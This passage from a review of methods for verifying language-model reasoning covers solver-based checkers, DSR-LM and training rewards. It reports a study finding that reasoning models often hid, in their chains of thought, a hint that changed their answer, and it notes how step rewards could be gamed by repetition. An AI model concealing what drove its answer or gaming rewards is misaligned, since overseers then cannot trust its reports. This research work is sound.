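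Some of the improvement may come from learning the benchmark's conventions. The program learned its rules from the models' reasoning, but Chen and Ma then checked them against CLUTRR's official rules and added any that were missing. When two answers would be possible in a real family, the program steers the model towards the one CLUTRR counts as correct.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, separated reading a story from reasoning about it. He trained a small attention layer, a neural-network component, to combine family relations. When the layer received the stories' graphs, as LMLP received its facts, it answered every question of five to ten hops correctly. When it worked from the text with the help of a seven-billion-parameter language model, it scored 64.6% across all the test stories, compared with 33.3% for the language model alone. Among the published results that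 Mohsenvand found for systems without hand-written rules, GPT-4o scored between 57.6% and 61.9%, and the best reasoning model scored 73.2%.

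## How later research checks reasoning steps

LMLP controls what enters a chain by replacing every sentence the model writes with a stored fact. Most later methods let the model reason freely and then test what it wrote. This means they can work on questions for which nobody has built a database, and they expose mistakes that LMLP would silently replace. But they need a reliable way to translate prose into a form a program can check.

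Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, made models' reasoning easy to translate into logic by controlling the questions. Their data set, PrOntoQA, appeared two months before the LMLP preprint. A program generates each question from a small artificial world described in first-order logic, often with invented categories such as "tumpus" and "wumpus". Because Saparov and He knew each question's logical form, they could parse the models' prose into symbolic proofs. They found that GPT-3 and InstructGPT usually got individual deductions right, even about fictional worlds, but planned proofs badly. When several steps were valid, the models didn't explore the alternatives systematically. LMLP has a related weakness because it can't undo a step.

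Another approach is to have a language model check the steps. In 2023, Ling, Fang and colleagues (*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*) gave ChatGPT 50 sound and 50 flawed chains of reasoning from each of six data sets. Without examples to imitate, it accepted nearly every chain and caught only 2% to 6% of the flawed ones, so its accuracy was about 50%. Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant premises distracted the model. They had it number its premises, cite the ones each step used, and check each step against those premises alone, which made the checks much more reliable.

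Even then, the judge was a language model that could also make mistakes. The methods below do at least part of the checking with a solver, a program that uses fixed logical rules to determine whether a statement follows from others.

### How VeriCoT turns sentences into formulas

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, check a finished chain one step at a time. One of their examples asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. The source document says that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The method, VeriCoT, handles each step of the model's answer as follows:

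1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates the step into a formula. It reuses the terms from earlier steps where it can and defines new ones where it must. "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" becomes age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.
2. The solver Z3 tests whether the statements established so far contradict the formula or imply it.
3. If they do neither, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, the document or common sense. Here it adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
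4. Z3 tests the step again with the new premises. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

A solver can test whether a statement follows from the premises by assuming the opposite. To test the statement that Charlie is not over 18, for example, it assumes that he is. This contradicts the rule about ages and birth years, so no assignment of values satisfies both the assumption and the premises. The original statement must therefore be true if the premises are.

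VeriCoT labels a failed step "contradiction", "ungrounded" (the premises don't support it) or "untranslatable". The first two are easy to confuse. On the printed premises, the step "Charlie is at most 15" is ungrounded, though Feng and colleagues write that it would contradict the rule about ages. The rule sets only an upper limit of 18, so Charlie could be 14.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (small sets of artificial facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (tax law). They also returned the errors to the model and let it revise its chain of reasoning. The figures below are percentages, and those for failing chains are calculated from the published rates.

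| Data set | Chains that pass | Correct answers among passing chains | Correct answers among failing chains | Chains that pass after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 | 60.1 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 | 33.4 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 | 25.2 |

Feng and colleagues call passing VeriCoT's check a strong predictor of a correct answer. This is true on ProofWriter, but on BioASQ the chains that passed were only about four points more accurate than those that failed. Most chains on BioASQ and SARA failed, though the failing chains usually reached a correct answer. Some of these may have reached it through bad reasoning, which a checker should catch, while others may have failed because of VeriCoT's own mistakes.

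Revision made the chains easier to verify but did not improve the answers much. Overall accuracy rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA, and fell by 1.7 on ProofWriter.

### Checking while the model is still writing

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each reasoning step before the model writes the next, because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. The model must write out its premises, any background assumptions and its conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. A language model also judges whether the premises come from the question and whether the assumptions are acceptable.

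LogicTrack combines the two results into a score. If the score is too low, the model gets a short description of the error and tries the step again. This is closer to Prolog's backtracking than anything in LMLP's default procedure. But when the retries run out, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring attempt and moves on, so a finished chain can contain steps that never passed Z3's check.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight benchmarks. With LogicTrack, the share of questions with both a correct answer and a fully verified chain rose by 8 to 25 points, depending on the model. Answer accuracy rose by 7.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 0.2 to 4.3 points for the other six. Part of the first gain follows from the study's design, because the same kind of check is used to guide the model and then to grade its chains.

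Most of the improvement in answers may not come from the solver either. On the tax-law questions, GPT-4o-mini gained 10.7 points when LogicTrack used only the language model's judgement of the premises, and 12.9 when it also used the solver. Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly more without the solver (11.0 points) than with it (10.7). The solver had a much larger effect on how many steps passed verification.

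*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation by limiting what the model can write. The model solves logic puzzles by making one short claim at a time, for example that Alice's pet is the cat. A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities, crosses out those the claim excludes and fills in any cell with only one option left. It rejects a claim that contradicts the grid.

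This is a weaker test than VeriCoT's, because a claim can be consistent with everything known without following from it. If the only clue is that Alice doesn't have the dog, the program would accept a guess that she has the cat, even though she could have the fish. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a fabricated claim can pass this way.

With Claude Haiku, SymStep solved 12 of 14 puzzles, and all 14 when it also told the model which cell had the fewest options left. Ordinary chain of thought solved none. In a separate test, the hints alone led to a perfect score, while the checks alone reached 72%. The model apparently needed help choosing its next step more than it needed its mistakes corrected, which fits Saparov and He's finding about proof planning. The samples are tiny, and Usmanova and colleagues say their baseline scores for a second model, Claude Sonnet, need to be re-evaluated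 with a corrected program for reading the answers. A similar fault might have lowered the baseline scores for Haiku.

### When the translation is wrong

A solver checks the formula it receives, which may differ in meaning from the original sentence. Take the argument that Donald is Richard's father because he is the son of Richard's grandmother. If the translator adds "a grandmother's son is a father" as common sense, the solver will accept this invalid step. If the translator swaps the two names in a sound argument about Richard's father, the solver may reject it. Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT can prove that the translated steps follow from the premises but can't guarantee that the premises or the original sentences are correct.

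VeriCoT's evaluation measured part of the problem by having a language model judge the added premises. Depending on the data set, the judge found that the source did not support 4% to 13% of the premises VeriCoT had attributed to it. The judge also rejected 7% to 16% of the common-sense premises. The judge can be wrong, and these rates are for single premises, while a chain of reasoning may need several.

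Translations can also fail to run. Chen, Cao and Pan (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, used a small model to split reasoning chains into steps and a stronger one, o3-mini, to translate the steps for Z3. They report a solver success rate of about 72%, apparently the share of cases that Z3 could process. Their verifier counts a step as correct when it can't reach a conclusion, so a step can pass because its translation failed. Their score for the whole process was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this also reflects mistakes in splitting the chains.

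The choice of formal language also matters. In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) had models translate the same logic problems into different formal languages, with different amounts of explanation in the prompt. Overall accuracy varied by up to 53.2 percentage points. A low score in such a system may therefore reflect the notation more than the model's ability to reason.

Some methods try to distinguish errors in reasoning from failures in the checking process. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. They point out that a correct step can become unprovable if its translation is wrong, or can go unproved because the prover runs out of attempts. Their checker therefore records whether each step needed no proof, could not be translated, was proved or remained unproved. A small neural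 network then uses the whole sequence of results to estimate whether the solution is right. *SymDiag* (2026) rewrites a step in stricter language before translating it and sends only approved translations to the solver.

### DSR-LM and the cost of misreading a story

Hanlin Zhang worked on DSR-LM, a method that leaves deduction to a program (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming*). A language model reads a story and estimates how likely each family relation is, and a symbolic engine then applies rules to these estimates. If a brother relation has a probability of 0.9 and a daughter relation 0.8, the engine gives the niece relation that they imply a probability of 0.72. Unlike LMLP, DSR-LM can reach only conclusions that its rules permit.

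The engine is differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in any estimate or rule would affect the final answer. DSR-LM can therefore improve both its reading and its rules using only the final answers. It gets its first rules by asking a language model to complete phrases about relatives, then adjusts their weights.

After training on CLUTRR stories with two or three facts, DSR-LM correctly answered 61.0% of questions with two to ten facts. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 28.6% when it answered directly and 25.6% with chain of thought. These scores are dated, but the breakdown of the errors is still useful. When a version of DSR-LM was given the correct family relations instead of a story, it got 98.8% of the questions with four to ten facts right.

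Most of the difficulty was therefore in reading the text. The part that identifies relations was right 84.7% of the time. If errors were independent, it would get all the relations right in only 44% of questions that needed five, and 19% of those that needed ten. In one example, the model mistook a father and daughter at a dance for husband and wife.

A symbolic engine also applies a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Three of DSR-LM's ten highest-confidence rules conclude that a child's aunt or uncle is a given parent's sister or brother, though they could just as well be the other parent's sibling. DSR-LM had learned a convention that works on the benchmark, and its deductions are valid only under that convention.

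### Solver checks as a training reward

Developers can also use a solver during training to reward a model for good steps as well as a correct answer. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with SPRING in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, and test it on logic puzzles. The model translates the clues into formulas, writes each step in both prose and logic, and gives a solution. The solver Z3 then checks the steps.

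Rewarding every valid step would have an obvious flaw, because a model could collect rewards by repeating itself. SPRING therefore rewards a step only if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone, and if it doesn't merely restate a clue. The total reward is

R = 0.15p + 0.10f + 0.60a + (0.5 + 0.5a)(0.40n + 0.30c − 0.15d)

Here p records whether the program can parse the output, f whether the format is right, and a how accurate the answer is. The letter n stands for new valid deductions, c for consistency between the steps and the solution, and d for contradictions. The second half of the formula applies only if the translated clues are consistent with each other.

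On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, Qwen3-1.7B solved 54.0% after training with SPRING, compared with 38.6% for the best version trained without rewards for its steps. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the scores were 77.9% and 70.9%. When Ali and colleagues removed the reward for new deductions but kept the rest, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 19.3%, so avoiding contradictions alone was a poor training target.

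The translation, which the model writes itself, is again the weak point. Z3 can confirm that the translated clues have a single solution, but not that they match the original puzzle. The weight on accuracy limits this risk, but a model with a wrong answer can still earn half of the reward for its steps.

### Valid reasoning and faithful reasoning

All of these methods check whether the written steps support the conclusion. This is different from checking whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. A model could write a valid argument for an answer it reached in another way.

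Researchers do not always use "faithful" consistently. Beiser and Penz first define a faithful chain as one that corresponds to how the model arrives at its answer, but later call a chain faithful if its result follows from its steps. In the LMLP paper, Zhang and colleagues had human judges assess the "faithfulness" of a path, but the judges assessed only the path itself, not how the model chose it.

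Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option or the answer itself in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission.

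A solver could catch some of these chains. If the hint points to a wrong answer, an argument for that answer must contain a false premise or an invalid step. But when the hint is correct, every step may be true and valid, so the solver would find no error. Conversely, a model that reasons badly may describe that reasoning accurately.

LMLP can't be used to test whether a hint changes the model's answer, because it starts with the claim it has to prove and the model never chooses an answer. Its chains accurately record which facts the program selected, but they don't explain why the language model wrote the sentences that led to those selections.

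### Citations of the LMLP paper

The clearest link from LMLP to later work is a self-citation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite the preprint under its 2022 title when they argue that methods tied closely to natural language struggle to draw robust inferences from facts. Hanlin Zhang and Eric Xing co-wrote both papers, so the citation shows continuity in their research more than influence on others.

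The solver-based checkers seem to have developed separately from LMLP. Hu and colleagues do not cite the LMLP paper, and describe VeriCoT and another method, LogicReward, as the first steps towards their own. Chen, Cao and Pan do not cite it either, and say their checker was inspired by Logic-LM, a 2023 system that translates whole problems for a solver.

Zhang and colleagues cite Saparov and He, but distinguish PrOntoQA from their own work because its problems are in natural language rather than "interpretable symbolic structures". This overstates the difference, because each PrOntoQA question has a known logical form, and Saparov and He used the dataset to test the inferences that LMLP does not check.
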